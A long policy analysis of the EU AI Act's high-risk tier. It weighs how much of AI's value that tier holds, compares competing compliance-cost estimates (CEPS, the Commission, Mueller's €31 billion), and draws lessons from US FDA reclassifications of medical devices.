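Surveys of European businesses cover more kinds of AI. The share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), which summarizes a report by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*, which also uses Eurostat data, reports that more than 34% of firms using AI apply it to marketing and sales, and more than 27% to workflow and administration. Nearly half of all firms in information and communication use AI, as do over 30% in professional and scientific services, but no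 other sector reaches 16%. Most of these uses probably fall into the lighter tiers.

Managing staff is the exception. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized companies, which found that 42% already use AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers organise and supervise work). Among those users, 47% apply it to customer service, 36% to monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% to logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

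AI that monitors and evaluates individual workers is high-risk under Annex III. If all the monitoring in the survey were of this kind, about 15% of the companies would be using a high-risk system (36% of 42%). The real figure must be lower, because some of the software isn't AI and some may measure teams or production lines rather than individuals. Even so, judging by the survey, the most common high-risk AI in Europe could be fairly mundane management software. Only 2% of the companies let software make management decisions entirely on its own, but a system stays high-risk even if a human makes the decisions.

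None of these figures accounts for how much each use is worth. Anthropic has tried to do this by giving each task an approximate dollar value based on the median US wage in the occupation that normally performs it, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. An hour of a programmer's work then counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. This is better than counting conversations, but it still values a task by what the worker earns and leaves out what the result is worth to anyone else.

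Anthropic's data on computing costs show how inaccurate such proxies can be. Conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Marketing managers, for example, earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, while conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. It takes only a few lines to answer whether two medicines are safe together, yet the right answer could keep someone out of hospital.

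Another approach is to ask which kinds of AI are associated with higher output per worker. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, found the strongest associations for image recognition and process automation. These don't establish that AI raises productivity, since more productive firms may be quicker to adopt it. The kinds of AI she compared also don't map onto the risk tiers, because image recognition is high-risk when it looks for tumours but usually not when it looks for scratches on furniture on a production line.

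Hospital budgets would be more informative, but only if they separated diagnostic software from note-taking, billing and appointment booking.

Even perfect spending data might not show how the value divides between high-risk and low-risk uses. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, and the most valuable uses they described often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Suppose a clinic redesigns its day around a high-risk scan reader and a low-risk automatic note-taker, and then treats 20% more patients. Nobody could say with confidence how much of the increase came from each tool.

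### Benefits that never reach the accounts

Existing measures mostly capture private value, which is what a company gains from higher revenue or lower costs, and leave out the rest of social value. Private and social value are probably close for a tool that drafts marketing copy, because most of the benefit is saved staff time, but they can differ greatly for a tool that detects disease.

Measuring only labour savings can miss most of an AI application's value. Suppose a hospital group uses AI on 100,000 scans a year, saving a radiologist five minutes on each. That saves about 8,300 hours, worth €750,000 at €90 an hour. Suppose the AI also catches 20 cancers early enough to give each patient five more years of good health. If society values such a year at €50,000, those 100 years are worth €5 million. The total benefit is then €5.75 million, of which labour savings make up only 13%.

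A Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography measured both the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. A productivity model like that of Misch and colleagues can include only the workload.

Transport has the same problem. When a company such as Waymo runs a taxi without a driver, a productivity estimate includes the saved wages but mostly leaves out the value of avoided crashes. Fewer crashes can even lower GDP slightly, because garages and hospitals have less work to bill for. Passengers and other road users benefit, but most of them never pay the company for the crash they avoided.

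So measures based on labour savings understate the value of AI in medicine and vehicles, the critics' strongest examples, but they may not understate the value of the whole high-risk tier. When an employer uses AI to find the best applicant, part of its gain is a loss to a rival that would otherwise have hired the same person. Software that monitors staff may raise profits by making people work harder for the same pay. In cases like these, social value can be smaller than private value, even before subtracting any harm from biased or mistaken decisions. Credit scoring is probably somewhere in between, since better scores can bring loans to reliable borrowers whom banks used to refuse, but can also just help one bank pass its bad risks on to another.

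Applications in the lighter tiers also have value that users don't pay for. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) shows that a third of people surveyed in the EU in 2025 had used generative AI in the previous three months, including 64% of those aged 16 to 24. Many of them pay nothing for it. Productivity forecasts and funding totals don't include the benefit to someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a confusing letter from an insurer.

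The high-risk tier's share of social value therefore depends on how much larger the hidden benefits are in that tier than elsewhere. The table below gives this share for different starting points. The multiplier is the social value per euro of measured value in the high-risk tier, divided by the same ratio for the lighter tiers.

| Share of measured value | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 |
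|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 68% |

Nobody has estimated the multiplier for the tier as a whole. For the hypothetical scan reader, it would be nearly 8 if social and measured value are equal in the lighter tiers. For software that ranks job applicants, it could be below 1. Estimating an average would require data on outcomes such as illness, injuries, loans and job matches, and on the number of systems of each kind in use.

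### What the estimates support

| Approach | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Projected productivity (Misch and colleagues) | About 30% of the gain is in work that the AI Act affects | Includes work outside the high-risk tier; omits health, safety and faster research |
| Investment (appliedAI Institute for Europe) | High-risk firms hold about 27% of funding and are 25% of firms | German start-ups only; July 2024; incomplete data |
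| Use (Anthropic, IO+, The Brussels Times) | Mostly explanations, writing, code, marketing and administration, with some staff monitoring | No value share; chatbot data miss specialised systems |
| Social value | No overall estimate | Could raise the high-risk share a lot, but not for every use |

The first claim is plausible on this evidence. If the tier's true share of labour savings were half the 30% ceiling, it would be 15%, which is the top of the Commission's 5% to 15% range for the tier's share of applications. The comparison is loose because one figure measures work and the other counts systems. The funding data, which compare like with like, show a far smaller difference and might show none if they were complete.

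The private measures don't support the stronger claim that most of AI's value is in the high-risk tier. At least 70% of the projected productivity gain and about 73% of start-up funding are outside it. For the tier to hold more than half of social value, hidden social benefits would have to make up the difference. The multiplier on its measured value would have to exceed 2.3 if the tier has 30% of measured value, or 5.7 if it has 15%. Diagnostic software could plausibly reach a multiplier that high, and driverless cars might too, but software for ranking applicants or monitoring staff probably couldn't. The critics would have a stronger case if they made this claim about medicine and transport rather than the whole tier.

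## Estimating what compliance costs per system

The critics' second claim is that high-risk duties cost more, relative to the value at stake, than duties in the lighter tiers. Published figures for a single high-risk system range from about €9,000 to €400,000. The lowest and highest figures both draw on the same 2021 study, and the range is wide mostly because of disagreement about which costs to count.

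### Building an estimate

Analysts usually start from the Standard Cost Model to estimate the cost of complying with a new rule. They list the activities the rule requires, estimate how many hours each one takes, multiply the hours by a wage, and add the cost of anything the firm has to buy.

An estimate of total compliance costs means little unless it separates one-off costs from yearly ones. A firm writes a system's initial technical file once, but it has to monitor the system for as long as it sells it. The estimate also has to separate costs the firm pays once for all its products from those it pays for each one. A single quality management system covers everything the firm makes, but each new product needs its own documentation, testing and conformity assessment.

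Analysts then subtract what the firm would have spent anyway to get the added cost. Suppose a firm spends €50,000 to test software that sorts job applications. Without the Act it would still have spent €40,000, because employers don't want software that ranks people badly. The added cost is €10,000, and analysts call the other €40,000 "business as usual". The business-as-usual figure is the least reliable part of any estimate, because nobody can observe what a firm would have spent without the law.

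### The study behind most of the figures

While the Commission was drafting the Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) applied this method for it in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They worked for the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that staff time costs €32 an hour.

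The draft rules had five main requirements, on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Meeting all five would cost €29,277 per system, or 17% of the development cost. About €11,000 of that pays for 343 hours of staff time. The rest pays for data, software, security tests and a fifth of a data scientist's time for a year.

Proving that the system complies costs far more, at least the first time. The researchers relied for this on Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a 100-employee firm that has no quality management system and brings one medical device to the European market.

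| Item | Paid per | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (set-up, training, paperwork) | Firm | €84,900–164,900 | – |
| Information security system | Firm | €30,000 | – |
| Outside audits of both systems | Firm | €65,100–97,650 | €9,000 |
| One full-time compliance employee | Firm | – | €62,400 |
| Technical documentation | Product | €10,000–30,000 | – |
| Review by a notified body | Product | €3,000–7,500 | – |
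| **Total** | | **€193,000–330,050** | **€71,400** |

Compliance therefore costs this firm between €264,400 and €401,450 in the first year. More than 90% of that pays for things that would also serve its second and third products.

For smaller firms, the researchers treated half of most one-off costs as fixed and scaled the other half with the number of staff. A firm of 50 would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year with one product. The same formula gives €177,000 to €252,000 for a firm of ten, so a firm with a tenth of Cobbaert's staff would still pay about two thirds as much. The €29,277 for the five requirements is an additional cost, although the two sets of figures overlap a little on documentation.

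Some of the assumptions probably make these figures too high for many providers. The researchers assumed that every firm pays for outside audits, which most Annex III providers won't need. Without the audits and the notified body's review, the range for a 50-person firm falls to roughly €156,000–231,000. According to the study, a 50-person firm with an existing quality management system would pay €159,000–202,000, but this includes the compliance employee's salary, which the researchers say is indistinguishable from normal practice in such a firm. Without that salary, the range is about €97,000–140,000.

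Other assumptions make the figures too low. Most experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The researchers also left out legal advice and the sales a firm loses while it waits for approval.

### How the Commission got a lower figure

The European Commission took its numbers from the same study. In its impact assessment, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if a notified body has to review the documentation.

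| Requirement | Cost in the study | Did the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because users pay for it |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because firms do this anyway |

The three items counted add up to €10,780. The Commission rounded this to €10,000 and then subtracted about a third for costs companies would incur anyway.

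Leaving out the cost of robustness is defensible for a firm that tests its products properly, since it has to make sure they work whether or not the law requires it. Leaving out human oversight is less convincing, because the Commission puts that cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the deployer, and an employer or hospital that has to pay it will presumably pay less for the system. The Commission itself notes later in the same assessment that it makes no economic difference whether an obligation falls on the developer or the user.

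The quality management system matters much more than either. The Commission counted no cost for setting one up, reasoning that makers of products that already need an outside check have one. It presumed that firms selling remote biometric identification have one too, because no customer would risk buying from a supplier without one. These assumptions are reasonable for those two groups, but many Annex III providers belong to neither. For example, a start-up that sells hiring software and has never made a regulated product must also have a quality management system, and the Commission's figures include nothing for building it. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson also criticised the Commission for leaving out some of the study's cost categories.

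So the largest compliance cost, the quality management system, is mostly an added cost for firms that are new to regulation. A company that makes software for reading medical scans needs such a system under device law regardless of the AI Act, and has to pay only for the upgrade. For this item at least, medicine, the critics' strongest example, faces a smaller added cost than hiring software, whose social value is more doubtful.

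### Where the €31 billion came from

The best-known estimate is from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), which put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Mueller, a critic of the Act, was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry think tank in the United States. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

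The researchers whose numbers he had used replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that they suspected he had applied their 17% to all investment in AI. The arithmetic fits, because the higher of their two forecasts for EU investment adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues had assumed to be 10% of the total. Counting only those systems reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion. Subtracting the cost of what firms do anyway lowers it to €2.4 billion, and conformity assessment then adds about €2 billion.

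Mueller defended his figure in an exchange with a Commission official, reported by Tech Monitor. He called the 10% arbitrary and said the sectors with high-risk uses make up 35% of the European economy. He was right that nobody had measured the 10%, but he reached 35% by counting whole sectors as high-risk. Even if 35% of AI investment were high-risk, his method would give €11 billion, about a third of what he claimed.

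Mueller's figure of €400,000 for a small firm is harder to dismiss. It matches the top of the study's range for a firm without a quality management system, but the study's firm had 100 employees. Mueller applied the figure to a firm with up to 50, for which the study's maximum is €319,000. The Commission official called such a bill a "truly exceptional case", arguing that most of these companies already have quality management systems. Commission staff made the same argument in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) and said that including the cost would be "misleading".

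The Commission's own contractors, Renda and colleagues, were less sure. They expected smaller firms to be less likely to have a quality management system and warned that the upfront cost could keep some of them out of the market, though they also cautioned against overstating the damage. On this point, Mueller's argument seems stronger for start-ups, and the Commission's for established makers of regulated products.

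These two choices explain nearly all of the disagreement. Without the one-time and yearly costs, the bill for Cobbaert's firm falls from as much as €401,450 to between €13,000 and €37,500 for the product itself. The Commission's equivalent figure is €9,000 to €14,500. Most of the gap per firm therefore comes from the quality management system, including its audits and staff. For the economy as a whole, most of the gap comes from differences in the share of systems that each side treats as high-risk.

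Mueller also objected to subtracting business-as-usual costs. He argued that if firms already do most of what the Act requires, there is little need for it. The official replied that people's safety and rights can't depend on the goodwill of companies. Mueller's objection has some force, but only against counting inconsistently. Anyone who leaves a duty out of the costs because firms would perform it anyway should also leave the harm it prevents out of the benefits.

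### Which figures are measured

All of these are forecasts made before lawmakers had agreed on the text. The newer figures are less detailed. In November 2025, the Commission promised that its proposal for what became the AI Omnibus regulation would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. That total includes savings for national administrations, and the proposal also relaxed duties outside the high-risk tier, such as the one to train staff in AI, so nobody can turn the total into a saving per system. The Commission's supporting analysis also relies in many places on the 2021 impact assessment, so it probably still contains some of the old guesses.

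*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) estimates that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is more than twice the €1.5 billion that Renda and colleagues projected for 2025, and more than five times the Commission's upper estimate of about €600 million. Bonefeld-Dahl runs the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, whose members would pay much of that cost.

Surveys can't establish what compliance costs until the high-risk duties apply, because firms can so far report only what they have spent on preparing and what they expect to pay. The European Commission consulted a panel of small and mid-sized firms in autumn 2025, but only 106 replied, and the panel covered its whole package of digital reforms. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the Act for 2029, and better evidence may have to wait until then.

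The estimates do contain some measured numbers, most of them borrowed from other laws and products:

| Input | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of €32 an hour | Eurostat figure for the information and communication sector | Measured, but probably low for AI specialists |
| Conformity assessment of a lift, €25,200–31,000 | Interviews for an earlier EU evaluation | Reported by firms, for a different product |
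| First-year cost of the EU's data protection law: over €10,000 for 40% of smaller firms | Survey | Reported by firms, for a different law |
| Quality management system | One specialist's experience with medical devices | Informed guess, which six of eleven workshop participants found the most realistic |
| Hours per task; €170,000 to develop a system | Researchers' assumptions, discussed with industry | Guess |
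| 36% reduction for business as usual by 2025 | Ranking of industries by how much data they use | Guess |
| 10% of systems are high-risk | Assumption | Guess |

The business-as-usual figure is less reliable than its precision implies, because the researchers assumed that industries which handle a lot of data are better prepared for the Act and reduced each industry's cost accordingly. Nobody checked how many firms test for bias or keep adequate logs.

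The choice of method can matter more than any of these inputs. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost of compliance for one hypothetical firm and got about €4 million with one method and €301,200 with another. The firm has 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, so the higher figure comes from applying a 17% rate to all its revenue. Renda and colleagues derived that percentage from the cost of developing one small system, and applying it to a company's revenue or to a €20 million system gives a number that has little to do with the work involved.

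The study also leaves open who pays when one firm builds an AI system and another puts it into a product. It would be cheapest for the developer to have the system certified once for all its customers. But if each customer retrains the system on its own data, the checks may have to be repeated. Many firms now rent their AI from a supplier, so this question probably affects more products than it did in 2021.

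### What a fixed cost does to small products

A reasonable estimate of first-year compliance costs for a small firm starting from nothing is €300,000. This is near the top of the study's range for a firm with 50 employees and includes some allowance for legal fees, which the study left out. The burden depends on how much the product earns. The last column below assumes the firm keeps 20% of revenue as profit before paying for compliance.

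| Yearly revenue from the product | €300,000 as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 30% | 18 months |
| €10 million | 3% | 8 weeks |
| €100 million | 0.3% | Less than a week |

The compliance cost could easily determine whether a firm launches the smallest product, but it is negligible for the largest, where the firm will worry much more about delay.

Most of the first-year cost is paid only once, so comparing it with a single year's profit, as Mueller's 40% figure does, exaggerates the burden. If his small firm pays €330,050 once and €71,400 every year, its average annual cost over five years is about €137,000, or 14% of its yearly profit. That is still a lot for a firm with a turnover of €10 million.

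Compliance also costs a firm much less for its second product than for its first. On the study's figures, the second would cost about €42,000 to €67,000, covering the five requirements, the documentation and the notified body's review. A company with ten high-risk products therefore pays far less per product than a start-up with one. Large companies don't always get this advantage, though. The Commission points out that many AI systems are made to order for one customer, and the developer may then have to repeat work such as checking the training data.

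The Commission concluded that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry for smaller firms. It based this partly on comparing its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 with the value added of the average small or mid-sized European firm, €174,000 a year. In the study's own figures, however, the part of the first-year cost that doesn't depend on staff numbers is €167,000 to €236,000, about as much as that average firm produces in a year, or more. Few firms that small make high-risk AI, but those that do are often start-ups with one product and little revenue.

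A fixed cost therefore falls hardest on small firms and small markets, which aren't the same as the most valuable uses. Software that detects a common cancer might earn €100 million from hospitals across Europe. Compliance would take only 0.3% of that revenue, although the product may be among the most valuable in its tier. A program that ranks applicants for seasonal jobs at ski resorts might earn €1 million and lose 30% of it to the same cost, but society would lose little if the firm stopped selling it.

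The critics have a stronger case when a product has few customers but matters a great deal to them. Suppose 40 hospitals pay €25,000 each for software that detects a rare heart defect in newborns. The revenue is again €1 million and the burden is again 30%, but here the rules could stop a product that saves lives.

The second claim is then true in a weak sense. Minimal-risk systems have no new duties, so almost any compliance cost for high-risk systems is larger in proportion to their value. But for a product with large sales, the direct cost is well under 1% of revenue, too little to hold back much valuable AI. Any heavy burden on such products would have to come from delay.

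### Relief for smaller firms

The Act already gives some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. They can use simplified technical documentation. Authorities take their size into account when setting fines, and notified bodies are supposed to do the same when setting fees. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a system under an authority's supervision, offer free advice. Firms with fewer than ten employees can also run a simplified quality management system.

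The Commission's AI Omnibus proposal would extend this relief to larger firms. It would make the simplified quality management system available to all small and medium-sized enterprises, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. It would also extend much of the other relief to "small mid-caps", which Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in annual turnover.

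Simplifying the quality management system is the right place to start because it is the largest one-off cost. The saving will depend on guidelines the Commission has promised on which parts a smaller firm may simplify. If the simplified version cost half as much to set up, a 50-person firm would save €30,000 to €60,000, or 14% to 19% of its first-year bill. The firm would still have to pay someone to run the system, and that salary is more than the saving.

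Public support can also reduce compliance costs. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *The AI Act* puts the cost for Pellegrino and colleagues' hypothetical firm at €229,444 if it uses public support centres and test facilities, about a quarter less than the €301,200 it would otherwise pay. In its impact assessment, the Commission also expected such support to offset some, but not all, of the cost for smaller firms.

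As the proposal notes, the amendments have no effect on "the substantive requirements" for high-risk systems. Most of the work of meeting those requirements is the same for a firm of 20 people as for a firm of 2,000.

The relief is also based on company size, even though the burden depends on how large the market is. A start-up selling a hiring tool across Europe would qualify, but a large device maker considering the heart software for 40 hospitals would not. The device maker might well decide that €1 million a year isn't worth the trouble.

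## What happened when US medical devices changed tier

Estimates of compliance costs leave out the products that firms delay or never build, and this loss may be the greatest harm from a heavy tier. To measure it, researchers need a case where a regulator moved some products to a lighter tier and left similar ones where they were. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this with hundreds of types of medical device since 1980. Patents, product launches and injury reports show what happened after those changes.

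### Three classes and their routes to market

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The law created three classes, and the FDA assigns each type of device to one of them. The types are narrow. For example, soft contact lenses for daily wear are a different type from those for extended wear.

| Class | Example | Share of device types | Usual route to market |
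|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | 41% | Registration of the facility, usually with no review of the device |
| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pump | 56% | 510(k) clearance |
| III (high risk) | Coronary stent | 2% | Premarket approval |

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are usually enough. Premarket approval, the stricter route, generally requires clinical trials showing that the device is safe and effective. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 devices through 510(k) and approved 15 new ones through premarket approval.

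A device unlike anything on the market starts in Class III by default, because nobody yet knows how it might fail. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class immediately. Annex III of the AI Act has the opposite default, since a new use that isn't listed there starts outside the high-risk tier.

### What companies said the routes cost

The standard cost figures come from Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), who surveyed 204 device companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. Taking a 510(k) product from concept to clearance cost them $31 million on average, $24 million of which they attributed to dealing with the FDA. For products that needed premarket approval, the figures were $94 million and $75 million.

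The companies also reported that 510(k) clearance took ten months from the first filing, not counting any discussions before filing. Companies that first talked to the FDA about a clinical study needed 31 months from first contact to clearance, and premarket approval took 54 months counted the same way. The companies said equivalent products took seven and eleven months, respectively, in Europe.

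There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. Industry associations supported the survey, and most respondents were early-stage firms reporting their own costs, although the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers analysed and verified the data. According to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), only about 20% of the companies contacted replied, and companies with a grievance had more reason to reply than satisfied ones. An FDA spokesman also called the comparison with Europe "apples to oranges", because companies approach the FDA earlier in development.

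The $24 million covers all activities that depend on the FDA or relate to it, including tests that a careful manufacturer would run anyway, so it isn't an added cost either. Class III products also tend to be harder to develop and test, so the $51 million gap between the two routes doesn't show what a manufacturer would save if the FDA moved its product from Class III to Class II.

Even if the survey's figure for the FDA's share is several times too high, the cost would still far exceed the roughly €300,000 that a small firm might pay in its first year under the AI Act. A change of tier should therefore matter more to a device maker than to most providers of high-risk AI.

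### Comparing devices that moved with devices that stayed

The economist Parker Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compiled the FDA's reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked them to patents, FDA submissions, insurance claims and injury reports. He studied two kinds of moves to a lower class. The FDA moved twelve device types, including daily-wear contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It also moved a larger group of simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, mainly in two batches in 1996 and 1998.

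The main analysis excludes tier changes that companies had requested. A company is most likely to request a lighter tier when it has a product ready to sell, so an increase in new products after such a change might have happened anyway.

His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose inventors filed 8 patents a year on a device type before it moved and 25 a year afterwards, while patents on similar types that stayed in their class rose from 8 to 13 a year over the same period. Five of the 17 extra patents would probably have come without the move, which leaves 12 as its effect.

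The FDA moved different device types in different years. Lenses that moved in 1994 are a poor comparison for a device that moved in 2002, because lens makers may still have been responding to their own change of tier. Rogers therefore made a separate comparison for each move, using only device types that had not moved as controls, and then pooled the results. Economists call this a "stacked" design.

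He tried three comparison groups: device types with similar levels of patenting beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only after his data end. The table shows his results with the first group, which he prefers. Each figure is for one device type in one year.

| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: effect | II to I: before | II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
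| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | No data |
| New firms | 0.07 | +0.42 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | No clear change | $147 | –32% |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | –1.8 |

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and submissions of new devices by about 315%. Submissions jumped almost immediately, so some of the "new" devices must have existed already, perhaps on sale in Europe or waiting for a cheaper route to the US market. Patent filings rose gradually over several years, which looks more like the result of new research.

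Entry by new firms rose by 600%, but from a low base. A typical Class III device type attracted one first-time company every 14 years before it changed tier, and one every two years afterwards. Across all twelve types, that is an increase from about one new firm a year to about six.

The 72% rise in new firms after devices moved from Class II to Class I comes from patent records, because most makers of Class I devices submit nothing to the FDA that a researcher could count. These firms were new to patenting in that field, and some may never have sold a device.

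The price result is less secure. Rogers could link only 15 of these device types to medical procedures in the insurance data. His 32% is a logarithmic measure, equal to an ordinary fall of about 27%. He used a language model to match devices with procedures, and with matches made by professional medical coders, the fall was only about 13%.

After devices moved to Class II, submissions from the least experienced quarter of firms, which the old rules had presumably burdened most, rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. This fits the earlier cost estimates, in which a fixed compliance cost takes up a far larger share of a small firm's revenue. It also suggests that surveying only the firms already in a heavy tier will miss many of the firms that the tier affects.

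Rogers found no fall in patents on similar device types, which suggests that inventors didn't simply switch from those devices to the newly favoured ones. He attributes this to specialisation, since many device inventors are practising doctors who work on the equipment they use. The extra work on the favoured devices therefore seems mostly not to have displaced other work, though his test can't rule out that investors moved money from more distant fields, such as drugs or software.

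Together, these results are good evidence that a heavy tier can hold back products, including some that the regulator considers safe enough for a lighter one. The evidence on safety is much weaker.

### Did more people get hurt?

Rogers reports no significant rise in serious adverse events after devices moved from Class III to Class II, using a combined measure of deaths, hospitalisations and other severe harms reported to the FDA. But hospitalisations alone rose significantly relative to the matched device types, by about three a year from a base of one every four years. Reported deaths rose by 0.9 a year, a result of borderline significance.

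Part of this increase probably reflects greater use, since about four times as many new devices reached the market and more patients presumably had one. Calculating harm per procedure would correct for this, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to insurance claims. The data are therefore too limited to show whether the lighter tier was as safe as the heavier one.

Rogers estimates that the extra innovation is worth about $53 million a year per reclassified type. If society values a death avoided at $10 million, 0.9 additional deaths cost $9 million, and a few hospitalisations add little. On these rough figures, the benefits exceed the additional harm unless the FDA's reports captured fewer than about one in six of the extra deaths. The $53 million is uncertain because it depends on standard assumptions about what a patent is worth to society.

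Moving devices from Class II to Class I appears to have made them safer, with reported hospitalisations 61–71% lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. The health economist Matthew Fiedler found a problem with the data behind this result when he reviewed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, just as many of these devices changed class. Reported injuries then rose sharply across the industry, whether or not devices had become more dangerous.

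A device type with 0.14 hospitalisations a year (see the table above) can't have 1.8 fewer, so the estimate must come mostly from a rise among the comparison types. It measures safety only if the new reports would otherwise have raised the counts in both groups equally.

Rogers has since added checks, which show that serious events reported by people other than manufacturers also fell, as did recalls, which companies find difficult to hide. But recalls of the reclassified devices followed the comparison group for about seven years before dropping to roughly half that group's level, and other changes over that time could have caused the drop. The checks make it less likely that the whole improvement is an artefact, but its size remains very uncertain.

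### Lawsuits as a substitute for approval

Rogers gives two reasons why safety might hold up, or even improve, under lighter rules. One is legal liability. In the early 1990s, courts often held that FDA clearance protected a manufacturer from injury lawsuits under state law. Makers of Class I devices had no such defence, because the FDA had not reviewed their products. A company whose device moved to Class I therefore avoided FDA review but could lose much more money if the device hurt somebody.

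If this explanation is right, large companies should respond more than small ones, because a small company can go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. Rogers found this pattern among publicly traded firms. After moves to Class I, the largest third were over 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety, and smaller firms responded less. Serious events also fell less among small firms.

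Rogers then looked at more than 200 device types that moved from Class II to Class I in 2015. Courts had already weakened the old defence, so these moves changed the approval rules without adding much liability. Safety neither improved nor got detectably worse, which he takes as a sign that liability had caused the earlier improvement.

The timing is a problem, however, because the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. Devices that stayed in Class II therefore also became easier to sue over, and those that moved in 1998 had already lost much of their protection. The 2015 result is also what one would expect if Fiedler is right, because the reporting change happened in 1996 and nothing similar happened in 2015 to create an apparent improvement.

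The 2015 moves may be more useful evidence for designing tiers, because they don't depend on the disputed data from the 1990s. The FDA stopped reviewing a large number of moderate-risk products before sale, about five more new firms a year entered the market for each device type, and neither injuries nor recalls changed measurably. The review may never have done much for safety. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance was not enough to assure safety.

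### How old a device should be before it moves

Rogers's other reason is that reviews find less as a device type matures. When a type is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and testing before sale helps to find them. After decades of use, engineers know the common failures and have written standards to prevent them.

To test this, he measured each type's age from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, whichever came earliest. He compared that age with the change in the share of reports that involved serious harm. Older types did better after reclassification. On his fitted lines, the expected effect on safety turns from harmful to neutral at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to I. More than 80% of current Class III types and a quarter of Class II types are already past those ages.

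It would be a mistake to write these numbers into law. They come from straight lines fitted to small, scattered samples, and when Rogers used a different safety measure, the relationship for Class II devices was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. But a regulator could apply the general idea without an exact threshold, by putting an unfamiliar type in a heavy tier and reviewing its position as evidence accumulates.

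### The devices were not a random sample

The FDA chose to move the device types for which it thought lighter rules would be enough. For the 1996 batch, it used an internal score based partly on deaths and injuries. For the 1998 batch, one criterion was that a type had no reported deaths in the preceding years. In the Class III cases, officials often waited until they had years of clinical evidence, and the contact lens decision took about a decade.

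The results therefore describe relatively safe members of each class and do not predict what would happen if the FDA reclassified pacemakers. Fiedler thinks the Class III results are unlikely to apply widely because the device types that moved differ so much from those that stayed. He is less worried about the Class II results, but asks why the FDA had originally put those devices in a different class from their supposed matches. He does accept that classification can have large effects on patenting and entry.

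All the device types were also well established. Rogers measured improvements to existing technologies, such as more comfortable contact lenses, not the arrival of new kinds of device. This matters for critics of the AI Act, who worry mainly about products that don't yet exist.

### Why the first firm waits longest

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with those that followed. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. She estimates that the extra delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

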